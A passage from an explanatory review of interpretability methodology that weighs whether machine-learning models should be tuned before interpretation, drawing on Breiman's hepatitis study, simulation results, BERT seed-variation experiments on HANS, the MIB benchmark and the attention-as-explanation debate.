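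They also used a circuit to make a prediction, which they tested on dense models. One sparse model tracked nested lists by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. This suggested it would lose track in a long list, where the average is spread over more text. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence of a shared weakness than the circuit alone, but those dense models were also small. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) cautions that its findings are "no guarantee that this approach will extend to more capable systems".

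Later work supports this caution. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to choose the next step in short logical proofs, then compared circuits from the dense version with circuits from a version in which 75% of the weights were zero. The connections in the two sets of circuits overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than chance. The attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but most of that similarity disappeared when Sheng and Fu broke ties between equally scored heads at random instead of by a fixed rule. This doesn't prove that the sparse version works differently, because two networks can run the same algorithm in different components, but it does mean that researchers can't assume a circuit from one version is present in the other.

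Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked at single weights. They deleted a weight, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short descriptions of those places. They scored each description by restoring the weight in some places only:

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

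Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight only where the description applies, and inverse is the share undone by restoring it only where the description doesn't apply. If these are 0.90 and 0.15, the score is 0.85. A description had to score at least 0.75 and could apply to no more than half of the text. On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models reliably had such a description. In two models with the same architecture, the figure was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the dense one. It was 0.4% for Pythia-70m, which is also dense.

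Those results support the claim that sparse models are clearer. But the method works on an unusual kind of network and almost completely fails on the ordinary kind. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to apply it to leading language models once someone finds a better way to divide up a dense network's parameters.

### Where the defence stops

A true description of one model does not by itself support claims about its architecture or its task. In the noise example, the model does use certain features, but those features do not help to predict the target, because Molnar and colleagues generated the target independently of them.

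A claim about XGBoost in general would be no safer. A search that scored different settings on held-out data would probably have favoured a model that predicts almost the same number every time, and SHAP would then have given every feature an importance close to zero. Each result would be true of its own model, but neither would show whether XGBoost in general relies on irrelevant features. The same limit applies to the comparisons of designs in the pathways study. To generalise from one model to a wider class, researchers need evidence from other models in that class, as Gao and colleagues had when they tried long lists on dense models.

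## The view that a model should be tuned before it is interpreted

Many researchers interpret a model to learn about something outside it, such as a disease or a language. The model can help only if it has captured how that thing works, and the usual sign of this is accurate prediction on new examples. So on this view, researchers should make a model as accurate as they reasonably can before interpreting it.

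### Breiman's case against poor predictors

Statisticians were arguing about this before most of today's interpretation methods existed. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes nature as a black box that turns inputs, such as a patient's test results, into outputs, such as whether the patient survives. He complains that most statisticians assume a simple formula for the inside of the box, fit it to the data, and treat its coefficients as facts about the world. But the coefficients describe the model's mechanism, and if the model imitates nature badly, conclusions about nature may be wrong. Breiman would test the imitation by comparing the model's outputs with nature's on the same new cases.

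One of Breiman's examples uses the records of 155 hepatitis patients, each with 19 variables; 32 of the patients died. He compared logistic regression, a standard choice in medicine, with a random forest, which grows many decision trees from random samples of the patients and takes the majority vote of their predictions. He estimated the error rates by holding out a random tenth of the patients, testing both models on them, and averaging the results of 100 such runs.

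| Model | Variables | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predict that everyone survives | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 | 14.3% |

The full logistic regression had its largest standardised coefficients on variables 7 and 11, but those two variables alone predicted worse than assuming that everyone survives. The random forest relied mainly on variables 12 and 17, which are highly correlated, and either one gave the forest most of its accuracy. A logistic regression on variable 12 alone had a lower error rate than one on all 19 variables.

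The two models might have disagreed only because Breiman measured importance differently in each, so he repeated the measurement on the logistic regression using permutation importance, the method he had used on the forest. Variables 12 and 17 still did not rank in the top three. Breiman concludes that the logistic regression had extracted little useful information from the data, and that people might have accepted its list of important variables if nobody had checked its error rate. He advises researchers to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

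The example has weaknesses. Breiman identified variables 12 and 17 using all 155 patients and then tested them on the same patients, which probably overstates how well they predict. In a comment published with Breiman's article, Efron, who had analysed the data before, notes that variable 12 or 17 came up as important in 60% of his simulated samples and variable 19 in 59%. He asks in what sense any of them is "important". The example also compares two kinds of model rather than tuned and untuned versions of one kind, so it supports tuning only to the extent that tuning improves prediction.

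Breiman himself didn't think accuracy was enough to identify the right model. He once trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions. All had about the same test error, but each gave a different picture of the data. Cox, another statistician who commented on the article, thought Breiman relied too heavily on prediction. Scientists often want to know what would happen under new conditions, such as how many fewer cancers there would be in the United States if doctors cut their use of X-rays by 10%. A model that predicts well under the old conditions may not help with that. These are good reasons to ask for more than accuracy, but they don't justify trusting a model that predicts badly.

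### How two errors combine

Murdoch and colleagues turned this kind of argument into a framework for machine learning. They ask for predictive accuracy (the model fits the data), descriptive accuracy (the interpretation fits the model) and relevancy (the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a problem it cares about). They write that if a model has learned a poor approximation of the relationships in the data, any information researchers extract from it is unlikely to be accurate.

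Some simple arithmetic shows how the two kinds of inaccuracy add up. Let t be the true effect of some feature, m the effect that the model has learned, and r the effect that the interpretation method reports. Then

r − t = (m − t) + (r − m)

The first bracket is the model's error and the second is the method's. Suppose the true effect is 3, the model has learned 2, and the method gives an estimate of 1.5. The estimate is too low by 1.5; the model accounts for 1 of that and the method for 0.5. A perfect method would give 2, which is still wrong about the data. If the method gave 2.5, the two errors would partly cancel and the estimate would be closer to the truth than a perfect method's, but only by luck, and the researcher would have no way of knowing.

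The first bracket matters a great deal to a researcher who wants to learn about the data, but not to one who only wants to describe the model. People who want to tune first and people who accept any trained model can therefore both be right about their own cases. No interpretation method can shrink the first bracket, because, as Murdoch and colleagues note, a model's predictive accuracy is fixed by the time anyone applies a method to the trained model. A researcher who wants to learn about the data therefore has to tune the model before interpreting it.

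They allow some exceptions. Interpretations of a model with low accuracy may still be useful if researchers check them in another way, for instance with a new experiment. When somebody audits a model for fairness, descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy. Tuning the model would defeat the purpose of the audit, because the auditor would be examining a different model from the one that makes decisions about people.

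But their framework also calls for accurate models in some studies of interpretation methods. One way to test a method is to generate data from a known formula, train a model on it, and see whether the method recovers the formula. Murdoch and colleagues point out that this works only if the model has learned the formula, which they judge by near-perfect accuracy on new data. If the model fits poorly, a wrong answer could come from either the model or the method. Singh, Ha and Yu (2021), in *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, repeat the point and call predictive accuracy the most common form of reality check.

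### A simulation with three models

Molnar and colleagues, whose example of a model trained on noise supports the case for studying any model, also ran a simulation that supports tuning first. They generated three random features and computed a target from two of them:

y = x₁² + x₂ − 5x₁x₂ + noise

They then trained three models on the data and drew partial dependence plots for each, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one feature. To find the height of the curve at x₁ = 0.5, a researcher sets x₁ to 0.5 in every example, leaves the other features alone, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for other values of x₁ gives the whole curve. Because Molnar and colleagues knew the formula, they could draw the true curves too.

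| Model | Training error | Test error | Partial dependence plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | High | High | Straight lines, which miss the curvature |
| Random forest | Low | Much higher | Noisy curves, especially at the lowest and highest values of each feature |
| Support vector machine | Low | Low | Closest to the true curves |

The linear regression underfits because it can only add up multiples of the features. The forest overfits, learning some of the noise. The version of the support vector machine that Molnar and colleagues used can fit smooth curves, and does so here without fitting the noise.

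A calculation by hand shows how badly underfitting can mislead. Suppose that each feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1. The average of x₂ is then zero, so the last two terms of the formula average to zero and the true curve for x₁ is x₁². This curve is U-shaped, falling from 1 to 0 and rising back to 1. The straight line that fits it best is flat, at a height of 1/3. A researcher who looked at the linear model's plot would conclude that x₁ has no effect, although it appears in two of the three terms.

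The same calculation shows that a good fit isn't always enough. The true curve for x₂ rises by 1 for each unit of x₂. But the effect of x₂ depends on x₁: when x₁ is 1, y falls by 4 per unit, and when x₁ is −1, it rises by 6. The plot averages these effects and hides the largest term in the formula. Even a perfect model would produce this plot, so the method causes the problem. Molnar and colleagues warn elsewhere in the paper that interactions between features can be masked in this way.

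Of the two poor fits, only the random forest's looks like a failure of tuning, and limiting the size of its trees might well improve it. Breiman had written that random forests do not overfit, but this one did, which is a good reason to measure error on new data instead of relying on a model's reputation. The linear regression fits a straight line whatever its settings, so it needs replacing or extra terms such as x₁².

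Molnar and colleagues write that most interpretation methods are designed to describe the model, and that a straight-line plot correctly describes a linear regression even if the regression is a bad model. They object when somebody uses the plot to draw conclusions about the process that generated the data, because then "an interpretation can only be as good as its underlying model".

They advise researchers to start with simple, interpretable models and to move to complex ones only if the gain in performance is large enough to matter. They cite a comparison across many data sets in which simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. Breiman was more inclined to choose the complex model and work out afterwards what it had learned. Under either approach, researchers have to measure how well the models predict before deciding which one to interpret.

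### Why discoveries fail to hold up

*Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (Allen, Gan and Zheng, 2023) reviews how scientists use interpretable machine learning to make discoveries, such as which genes are linked to a disease. Its list of reasons why a discovery might not hold up on new data begins with a model that fits the data poorly, followed by an interpretation that fits the model poorly. Other reasons have little to do with accuracy. A program that sorts data into five clusters will always find five, even if the data has none. The lasso, a type of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, tends to keep only one of several correlated features, so it may drop a gene that matters.

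Researchers often check a finding by repeating the analysis on random subsets of the data and keeping the results that recur. Allen and colleagues consider this necessary but not sufficient. If a linear model fits poorly, the lasso may select the same features from every subset even if they are neither predictive nor important. Untuned networks could likewise agree because they share a bad setting, so repeated runs can't replace a good fit when the claim is about the data. Allen and colleagues suggest comparing interpretations across several families of models, which is a better check because different families are less likely to share a flaw.

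A good average score can also hide a poor fit. In the hepatitis data, predicting that everyone survives is correct for 79.4% of patients but misses every death. Murdoch and colleagues had cautioned that a model may do much worse on one class than on the others. Sanchez and Yu (2026), in *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal*, include this concern in a five-tier framework for judging interpretation methods. Yu is also one of Murdoch's co-authors. The first tier contains the three requirements from 2019, but predictive accuracy now covers several measures, such as the worst-case error and the share of true cases the model detects, each broken down by important subgroups. The later tiers cover expert review, results that are stable and mean the same thing to different audiences, success on other data sets, and confirmation by new experiments.

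Sanchez and Yu apply the tiers to four methods, of which the iterative random forest, which Yu helped develop, does best. It grows a series of forests, each concentrating on the features that mattered in the previous one, and looks for combinations of features that repeatedly appear together. In a study of how human cells process RNA, it raised the score on held-out data from 0.44 to 0.51, where 1 is perfect. In a study of a heart disease, a version of the method predicted only slightly better than its competitors, but laboratory experiments confirmed four of the five genes and gene combinations it suggested.

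The heart study complicates the case for tuning first. Genes explain only part of the disease, so no model could have predicted it very well from genetic data, and requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the study. The model did at least as well as the alternatives, and that seems to have been what mattered. Four successes out of five is a small sample, though, and the experiments are better evidence for the discoveries than the model's accuracy is.

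### The argument from relevance

Another argument for tuning is that explaining a weak research model's mistakes is of little use outside the laboratory, because nobody deploys such a model. Murdoch and colleagues made relevancy a requirement, and Sanchez and Yu tie it to who will use an AI system and for what work. By that standard, a study of a weak entailment network would need another audience, such as researchers who want to use the same method.

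Several recent publications go further and call for work on large, current models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) proposes judging interpretability research by what its explanations enable people to do, and its checklist tells researchers to apply their methods to large-scale models and non-synthetic data. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift by its interpretability team, away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks and towards problems that matter directly for the safe development of artificial general intelligence. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on his team's new approach, Nanda describes working on safety problems in today's models and measuring progress on proxy tasks, which are testable stand-ins for the real goal.

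Researchers also have reasons not to study only the models that companies release. Trott points out that research or commercial interests determine which models exist, so existing models are not a representative sample of possible models. He thinks the field would benefit from more open models with controlled training. A researcher who wants to know what is generally true of an architecture may learn more from a set of networks with deliberately varied settings than from one highly tuned commercial model.

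Models built for research have problems of their own, however. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) tested four interpretation methods on 61 "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to have some odd behaviour so that researchers can check whether a method detects it. With one method, models that had learned the behaviour by imitating another model were on average 2.5 times less interpretable than models that had learned it directly, even when both showed it at the same rate. In one family of models, those trained on synthetic data were consistently less interpretable than those trained on outside data. A method's success on a research model may therefore depend as much on how that model was trained as on the method.

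The argument from relevance supports testing methods on realistic models, but it gives little reason to tune them. Tuning the four networks in the pathways study would have raised some of their scores without putting any of them into use. Some badly tuned models are in use, and findings about those are highly relevant. The argument is about deployment, and it favors tuned models only because companies usually tune the models they deploy.

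### How much tuning is enough

Anyone who tunes a model before interpreting it must also decide when to stop tuning. Ideally, a researcher would compare the model's error with the Bayes error, the lowest error any model could achieve given the noise in the data. In the three-model simulation, the Bayes error is known because Molnar and colleagues chose the noise. They acknowledge that it is unknown in most practical situations, so nobody can tell whether a model fits the data as well as possible. Human performance is only a rough guide, because a model could in principle predict the majority's choice of label more reliably than any one annotator.

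The hepatitis data shows that this is a practical problem. The lowest error rate Breiman could find in the literature was 17%, and his logistic regression had 17.4%. A researcher who compared the two would have concluded that the regression was about as good as any model could be, and would have reported variables 7 and 11. Only the forest's 12.3% showed how much the regression had missed, and the forest may have missed something as well.

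Researchers cannot tell which models are fully tuned, which is a serious objection to any rule that they should interpret only those models. It is less of a problem for a comparative rule, because a better result on the same data proves that a model has room to improve, even if nobody knows how much. In the pathways study, the BiLSTM entailment encoder scored far below the similar design that Naik and colleagues tested, and the gap seems too large to come only from comparing F1 with accuracy. Researchers therefore have good reason to doubt conclusions about entailment that depend on what this network failed to learn. The CNN-BiLSTM-CRF gives them no such reason, since it nearly matched the score that Ma and Hovy reached after a hyperparameter search, but its score doesn't show whether its remaining errors come from noise in the labels or from patterns it could still have learned.

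## The view that the development score is the wrong test

People who accept any trained model and people who want to tune first disagree about how high a subject model's development score needs to be. On the third view, no score can establish whether a model is fit to study, because a model may score well by using a shortcut, and one that scores poorly may still be good at the one thing a researcher wants to explain. The best evidence about high scores comes from models trained identically except for their random seeds.

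### One hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 entailment models from BERT, which Google had already trained on a large body of unlabelled text (pre-training). For each model, they added a small classifier on top of BERT and trained the whole network on MultiNLI for three epochs. This step is called fine-tuning, but it is training, not a search over hyperparameters. All 100 runs used the same settings and initial BERT weights, and differed only in the classifier's initial weights and the order of the training examples.

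On the MultiNLI development set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, so anyone who judged them by development score would have treated them as interchangeable. On average, two of the models gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs, which is much more agreement than their accuracy requires. Two models that were each right 84% of the time, and made their mistakes independently, would both be right on only about 71% of the pairs. All 100 models labelled 6,526 of the 9,815 pairs correctly, and all 100 got the same 526 wrong.

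McCoy and colleagues then ran the models on HANS, a test set that McCoy and Linzen had built with Ellie Pavlick to expose three shortcut heuristics. A model with the lexical overlap heuristic answers "entailment" whenever all the words of the second sentence appear in the first. A model with the subsequence heuristic gives that answer when the second sentence is an unbroken stretch of the first, as in "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced". One with the constituent heuristic does so when the second sentence is a complete grammatical unit of the first, as in "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

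For each heuristic, HANS has some pairs where the heuristic gives the right answer and some where it gives the wrong one. A model that always follows the heuristic scores 100% on the first kind and 0% on the second. HANS treats "neutral" and "contradiction" as a single answer, so guessing scores 50%.

The models averaged at least 96% accuracy on cases where the heuristics work. On cases where the heuristics fail, the models averaged 28% for lexical overlap, 5% for subsequences and 13% for constituents. These averages are far below what guessing would score, so the models had generally learned the heuristics. But some had learned them much more thoroughly than others, especially lexical overlap, where accuracy on the cases in which the heuristic fails ranged from 5% to 55%. Those cases cover five constructions, and in all of them the second sentence does not follow from the first.

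| Construction | First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | The tourist by the manager saw the artists | The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer | The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge | The athlete saw the judge | 12% | 72% | 45% |
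| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised | The author saw the judge | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor | The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Accuracy varied most on prepositional phrases. A researcher who studied the model that got 4% right might conclude that BERT ignores sentence structure, while one who studied the model that got 76% right might conclude that it has learned a good deal of it. The two models' development scores would differ by at most 1.2 points.

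McCoy and colleagues tested the models' behaviour without looking inside them. However, two networks that give different answers to the same input must compute different things, so a correct account of how one handles these sentences can't be correct for the other. Networks that give the same answers may also reach them differently, so a behavioural test may understate how much the networks differ.

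Sellam and colleagues measured agreement between models fine-tuned from their 25 copies of BERT. This let them vary the pre-training seed as well.

| Test examples | Agreement, same copy of BERT | Agreement, different copies |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| HANS, all pairs | 92.2% | 88.1% |
| HANS, pairs where the heuristics fail | 88.3% | 81.9% |

Most models get most of the pairs in the last row wrong, and two models that are both wrong count as agreeing, so even that row may suggest stronger agreement than there is. If two models each got 15% of the pairs right, roughly the average for the 100 models, and chose independently, they would agree about three quarters of the time. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pre-training seed.

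### Why a search can't choose between them

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues give a general account of such results in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training pipeline underspecified if it could produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

A small example shows what this means for interpretation. Suppose that each sentence pair has two features. Feature a is 1 if the sentences share their words, and feature b is 1 if the second sentence follows from the first. Suppose also that a and b are equal for every pair in the training and development data. A model that predicts

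w × a + (1 − w) × b

is then right about every one of those pairs, whatever the value of w. For the doctor and the lawyer, a is 1 and b is 0, so the model predicts w when the right answer is 0. A researcher who reads off the coefficients will report that word overlap has a weight of w. That is true of this model, but w is just the value that training happened to reach. Tuning can't help, because every value of w has a perfect development score.

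Real data is less extreme, since some MultiNLI pairs share most of their words and are still not entailments. A few of these are among the 526 pairs that every model got wrong. McCoy and colleagues suspect that training favors many solutions about equally, so small accidents determine which one a run reaches. They suggest using models with stronger built-in biases toward some kinds of solution, or training data that covers more constructions.

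D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended task. As an example of such a conflict, they cite a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink helped predict the labels, so one would expect every well-trained network to have the same fault. Faults caused by underspecification vary from one training run to the next.

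The HANS results look like a mixture of the two. No run got more than 4% of the passives right, while accuracy on prepositional phrases depended heavily on the run. It is therefore much safer to claim that BERT models fine-tuned in this way misread passives than to make a similar claim about prepositional phrases. The pathways study suggests that the entailment data may be insufficient to teach the task. The models tested on HANS scored far higher than the ones Fiacco and colleagues trained and still learned shortcuts, so poor performance can't be the whole explanation. But one model trained on the same data got 76% of the prepositional phrases right, so training on that data doesn't always produce the shortcut there.

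D'Amour and colleagues found underspecification in every application they tested, including medical imaging and predicting patients' outcomes from health records. They warn that choices made for convenience, such as the learning-rate schedule, can change a model's behaviour without changing its held-out performance. Two hyperparameter settings with the same development score may therefore produce quite different subject models. They recommend stress tests, such as comparing a model's performance across subgroups or changing an input in a way that should not affect the answer.

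All of this evidence comes from models with good scores. McCoy and colleagues showed that a high development score isn't enough, but they had no BERT model with 60% accuracy to compare with the others, so their results don't show that a low score is harmless.

### Competence at the behaviour

People who reject the overall score still need a way to choose a subject model. An obvious requirement is that the model can do the task they want to explain. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) adopt this rule in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, which traces a network's behaviour to its internal parts. They write that the model should generally do the task well, and should also do well on counterfactual inputs, altered versions of the test examples.

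The reason is partly mathematical. To test whether a circuit explains a behaviour, researchers replace the activations of everything outside the circuit with values from a counterfactual input and check whether the behaviour survives. Mueller and colleagues define the circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is how much higher the network scores the correct answer than the answer for the counterfactual input. Its value is m(N) for the full network, m(C) when only the circuit is intact, and m(∅) when everything has been replaced. If these are 4, 3 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.75. In a network that can't do the task, m(N) might be only 0.1. With m(∅) still 0, a chance fluctuation of 0.1 in m(C) would then change the faithfulness by 1.

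The table below gives the accuracy of four language models on the benchmark's main tasks. In the indirect-object task, the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is "Mary". The colour questions are multiple-choice, with the answer stated in the prompt. An asterisk marks the combinations of model and task that Mueller and colleagues used to compare methods for finding circuits.

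| Model | Indirect object | Colour questions | Addition | Subtraction | Science, easy | Science, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 71%* | 92%* | 96%* | 88%* | 93%* | 79%* |
| Gemma-2 2B | 83%* | 100%* | 65% | 43% | 79%* | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 99%* | 100%* | 37% | 29% | 73% | 58% |
| GPT-2 Small | 92%* | 6% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 3% |

GPT-2 Small averages 19% across the six columns, so it would fail almost any test of overall performance. But it completes 92% of the indirect-object sentences correctly, more than Llama, which is nearly 70 times larger. This is good evidence that a low overall score doesn't disqualify a model. However, Mueller and colleagues caution that GPT-2 Small may rely on qualitatively different mechanisms than larger models do, so an explanation of how it completes these sentences might not apply to Llama.

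Mueller and colleagues state the requirement without a pass mark, and no single accuracy cutoff separates the combinations of model and task they used from the rest. They used Llama at 71% on indirect objects but not Qwen at 73% on the easy science questions. These accuracies count an answer as wrong if the model produces something other than one of the options. When they scored only the model's preference among the options, Llama got every indirect-object sentence right and Qwen stayed at 73%. On that measure, any pass mark between 73% and 79% would reproduce their choices on tasks other than arithmetic. They left Gemma and Qwen out of arithmetic because those models split numbers into separate digits. The pass mark is an inference from their results, and they may have had other reasons for their choices. Llama's two scores show that how competent a model appears can depend on how researchers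 score it.

Competence can also be narrower than a score suggests. Qwen answered all the colour questions correctly when the options were labelled A to D, but only 52% when the labels were random letters. Llama's accuracy fell only from 92% to 90%. Qwen's perfect score therefore depended on familiar labels, much as the MultiNLI scores depended on word overlap.

A second part of the benchmark tests methods for finding where a network represents a particular concept. For this part, Mueller and colleagues discarded every example where the model got either the original or a counterfactual wrong. This filtering lets them include weaker models, such as Gemma on addition. If a model is right 65% of the time and its errors are independent, about 42% of original-counterfactual pairs will remain. But researchers then learn nothing about the errors, which Mueller and colleagues leave to possible extensions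 of the benchmark. High accuracy doesn't guarantee a clear finding either, since Llama got 96% of the additions right but the methods found only faint signs that it represents the carried digit.

The method needs a behaviour that the model shows consistently, and requiring that behaviour to be correct seems stronger than necessary. A network that reliably answers "entailment" for the doctor and the lawyer has a strong preference for the wrong answer, and the formula works just as well in that direction. Researchers who want to explain the overlap heuristic would do better to study a BERT model that gets none of the swapped sentences right than one that gets 66%.

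### Components that matter

A competent model may still have parts that contribute little to its performance, and studying those parts may explain nothing. This issue came up in a dispute about attention weights, which many researchers had read as an explanation of which words mattered to a network. Jain and Wallace objected in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that the weights did not correlate strongly with other measures of importance, and that very different weights could often produce nearly the same prediction.

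Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that some of the tests were unsuitable because the models didn't need attention. They trained LSTM classifiers on six of the same data sets, then versions that had to give every word equal weight.

| Data set | F1, learned weights | F1, equal weights | Difference | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 77.5 | 70.6 | 6.9 | Kept |
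| Type of anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 3.9 | Kept |
| Film reviews (IMDb) | 90.2 | 87.9 | 2.3 | Kept |
| Sentiment of sentences (SST) | 83.1 | 82.2 | 0.9 | Kept as borderline |
| Hockey or baseball | 94.2 | 93.4 | 0.8 | Set aside |
| World or business news | 96.4 | 96.0 | 0.4 | Set aside |

Wiegreffe and Pinter set aside the two news data sets, commenting that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Those data sets had the highest F1 scores of the six. Attention made the most difference to the diabetes models, which had the lowest scores. A researcher choosing models by score would have picked the least useful ones for studying whether attention is explanation.

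However, a very small difference in score can decide whether a data set is kept or set aside. The sentence data and the hockey and baseball data differ by only 0.1 points, and the latter has 334 test articles, so a single article could reverse their order. Training a new network with equal weights also shows only whether a network of this design needs attention for the task, while a researcher may want to know whether a particular trained network depends on it. A network that has learned to use attention may depend on it even if another could do without it. To find out, a researcher would have to equalise the weights in the trained network and measure how much its performance drops.

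In a further test, Wiegreffe and Pinter took the attention weights from the LSTM and imposed them on a simpler network that processes each word separately. On the diabetes data, that network reached an F1 of 75.3 with the LSTM's weights, 69.9 when it learned its own, and 40.4 with equal weights. They then trained a rival LSTM to make similar predictions with different attention weights. The simpler network reached only 50.3 with the rival's weights, which suggests that they were a worse guide to the important words. On the anaemia data, however, the rival's weights did as well as the originals (93.2 against 93.1). *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) concludes from the dispute that researchers must be extremely careful when they interpret attention patterns.

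### Findings that repeat

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained their main models with eight different seeds to see how much attention weights vary without any interference. The weights were surprisingly stable for the sentence data, but for diabetes they varied a lot on patients who didn't have the diagnosis. The diabetes models had most clearly passed the test of whether attention matters, but a description of where one of them attends might not hold for one trained with a different seed. The sentence models, whose weights were stable, had barely passed that test.

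Sellam and colleagues found a similar problem when they studied gender bias in coreference resolution, the task of working out which words refer to the same person or thing. They measured bias as a correlation and averaged it over 25 fine-tuning runs for each of several copies of BERT, which were pre-trained from different seeds. One copy averaged 0.37 and another 0.57. Chance variation in fine-tuning or in the choice of test examples was unlikely to produce a gap this large (p = 0.009). A researcher with only one of these copies would have reported a bias that was partly due to its pre-training seed.

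To measure this uncertainty, they propose a procedure called the Multi-Bootstrap. It randomly samples the available seeds and the test examples, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average result. After many repetitions, the spread of the averages shows how much a conclusion depends on which seeds and examples the researchers happened to have.

The number of runs also matters. Accuracy on the prepositional phrases in HANS had a standard deviation of 18 points across the 100 models, so the average of five runs would still have a standard error of 18/√5, or about 8 points. With 25 runs it would be 3.6. Most groups can fine-tune that many models, but pre-training them is much harder because each copy of BERT took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialised chips. Sellam and colleagues released their copies so that others would not have to repeat the work.

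Researchers must also decide what has to repeat. Going by Trott's results, a claim that Pythia models develop previous-word attention heads would pass the test, but a claim about a particular head in a particular layer would fail. All 100 BERT models misread passives, but they were all trained for three epochs, so the finding may not hold at other training settings.

### How far this differs from tuning first

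This view differs from "tune first", though one could argue that competence is a kind of performance and the two views are therefore versions of the same idea. Tuning aims for the highest possible overall score, whereas the competence test requires a sufficient score on one behaviour, after which further gains are unimportant. An untuned network can therefore pass the test, and tuning does not guarantee a pass, because the model with the best development score might get 4% of the prepositional phrases right.

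When the behaviour under study is the whole task, however, the competence score and the development score are almost the same, as with the entailment models in the pathways study. Their scores are F1 rather than accuracy, but a pass mark consistent with Mueller and colleagues' choices would probably exclude the BiLSTM encoder, at 57.4, and leave the decomposable attention model, at 72.8, in doubt. Both NER models would pass. A researcher would then have to improve or replace the BiLSTM encoder, so for this model the two views lead to much the same advice.

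They also disagree about what tuning would not fix. A tuned BiLSTM encoder would still come from a single training run, and the correlations between pathways and predictions would still not show that the model depends on those pathways. Without a hyperparameter search, Fiacco and colleagues could have checked the first point by training each design with several seeds, and the second by switching off a pathway and measuring the drop in F1.

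People who favour tuning could answer part of the objection by choosing settings on a stress test such as HANS instead of the development set. This would favour networks that avoid the three heuristics, although they might rely on a fourth. Using the test to pick individual runs would also change what the claim is about. The model that got 76% of the prepositional phrases right is interesting to study, but the average was 41%, so explaining its success would reveal little about what BERT usually learns from MultiNLI.

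## Whether lack of tuning distorts comparisons between architectures

Researchers can only compare two architectures by comparing trained networks, and every trained network has settings as well as a design. If one network happened to get better settings, a difference between the two may come from the settings rather than the design. This is a confound, meaning that two possible causes vary together and the data can't separate them.

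In the pathways study, Fiacco and colleagues found that a probe for antonym pairs had an F1 of 0.93 on the decomposable attention model and 0.38 on the BiLSTM encoder. If the probe scored 0.90 after somebody tuned the BiLSTM encoder, lack of tuning would account for 0.52 of the 0.55 difference and architecture for only 0.03. If it scored 0.40, nearly all of the difference would be due to architecture. With only one network of each kind, nobody can tell which case is closer to the truth.

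The comparison may be unfair even though nobody tuned either network, because two untuned networks can have settings of very different quality. Ma and Hovy's published settings, for example, came from a search on a design with a CNN for the letters of each word. Copying those settings into two networks, one with the CNN and one with an LSTM in its place, in effect tunes only the first. Fiacco and colleagues don't list their settings, so readers can't check whether this happened.

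### Two ways to process the letters of a word

The NER models are the easier pair to check, because other researchers have compared the same two components on the same data. In the pathways study, the network with the CNN encoder scored 10.7 F1 points higher on the development set than the one with the LSTM encoder.

Reimers and Gurevych (2017), in *Optimal Hyperparameters for Deep LSTM-Networks for Sequence Labeling Tasks*, trained more than 50,000 networks on five word-labelling tasks. They drew configurations at random, varying settings such as dropout, layer width and optimiser (the rule that turns the loss into changes in the parameters). For 217 configurations on the named-entity recognition data, they trained the network with a CNN encoder, with an LSTM encoder and with neither. The CNN and LSTM versions each had the best test F1 in 36.4% of the configurations, and the median difference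 between the two was 0.01 points.

This experiment has two limitations. Reimers and Gurevych gave every network an extra input that describes a word's capital letters and digits, which may have left less for either encoder to contribute. They also tested each encoder only at the size in its original paper, without searching for a better one.

In *Design Challenges and Misconceptions in Neural Sequence Labeling*, Yang, Liang and Zhang (2018) used no handmade inputs. They trained the CNN and LSTM versions with the same settings, mostly Ma and Hovy's, and five random seeds each. The mean test F1 was 91.11 with the CNN and 91.08 with the LSTM, and the difference was not significant. If the borrowed settings favoured either encoder, it should have been the CNN, but the LSTM did about as well. They also tried both encoders in three other designs, and the means never differed by more than 0.2 points.

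The two teams disagree about whether a character encoder is useful. Without one, the mean in Yang and colleagues' experiment fell by about 1.8 points to 89.31, while the median loss for Reimers and Gurevych was 0.11. The extra input about capitalization probably explains much of this difference.
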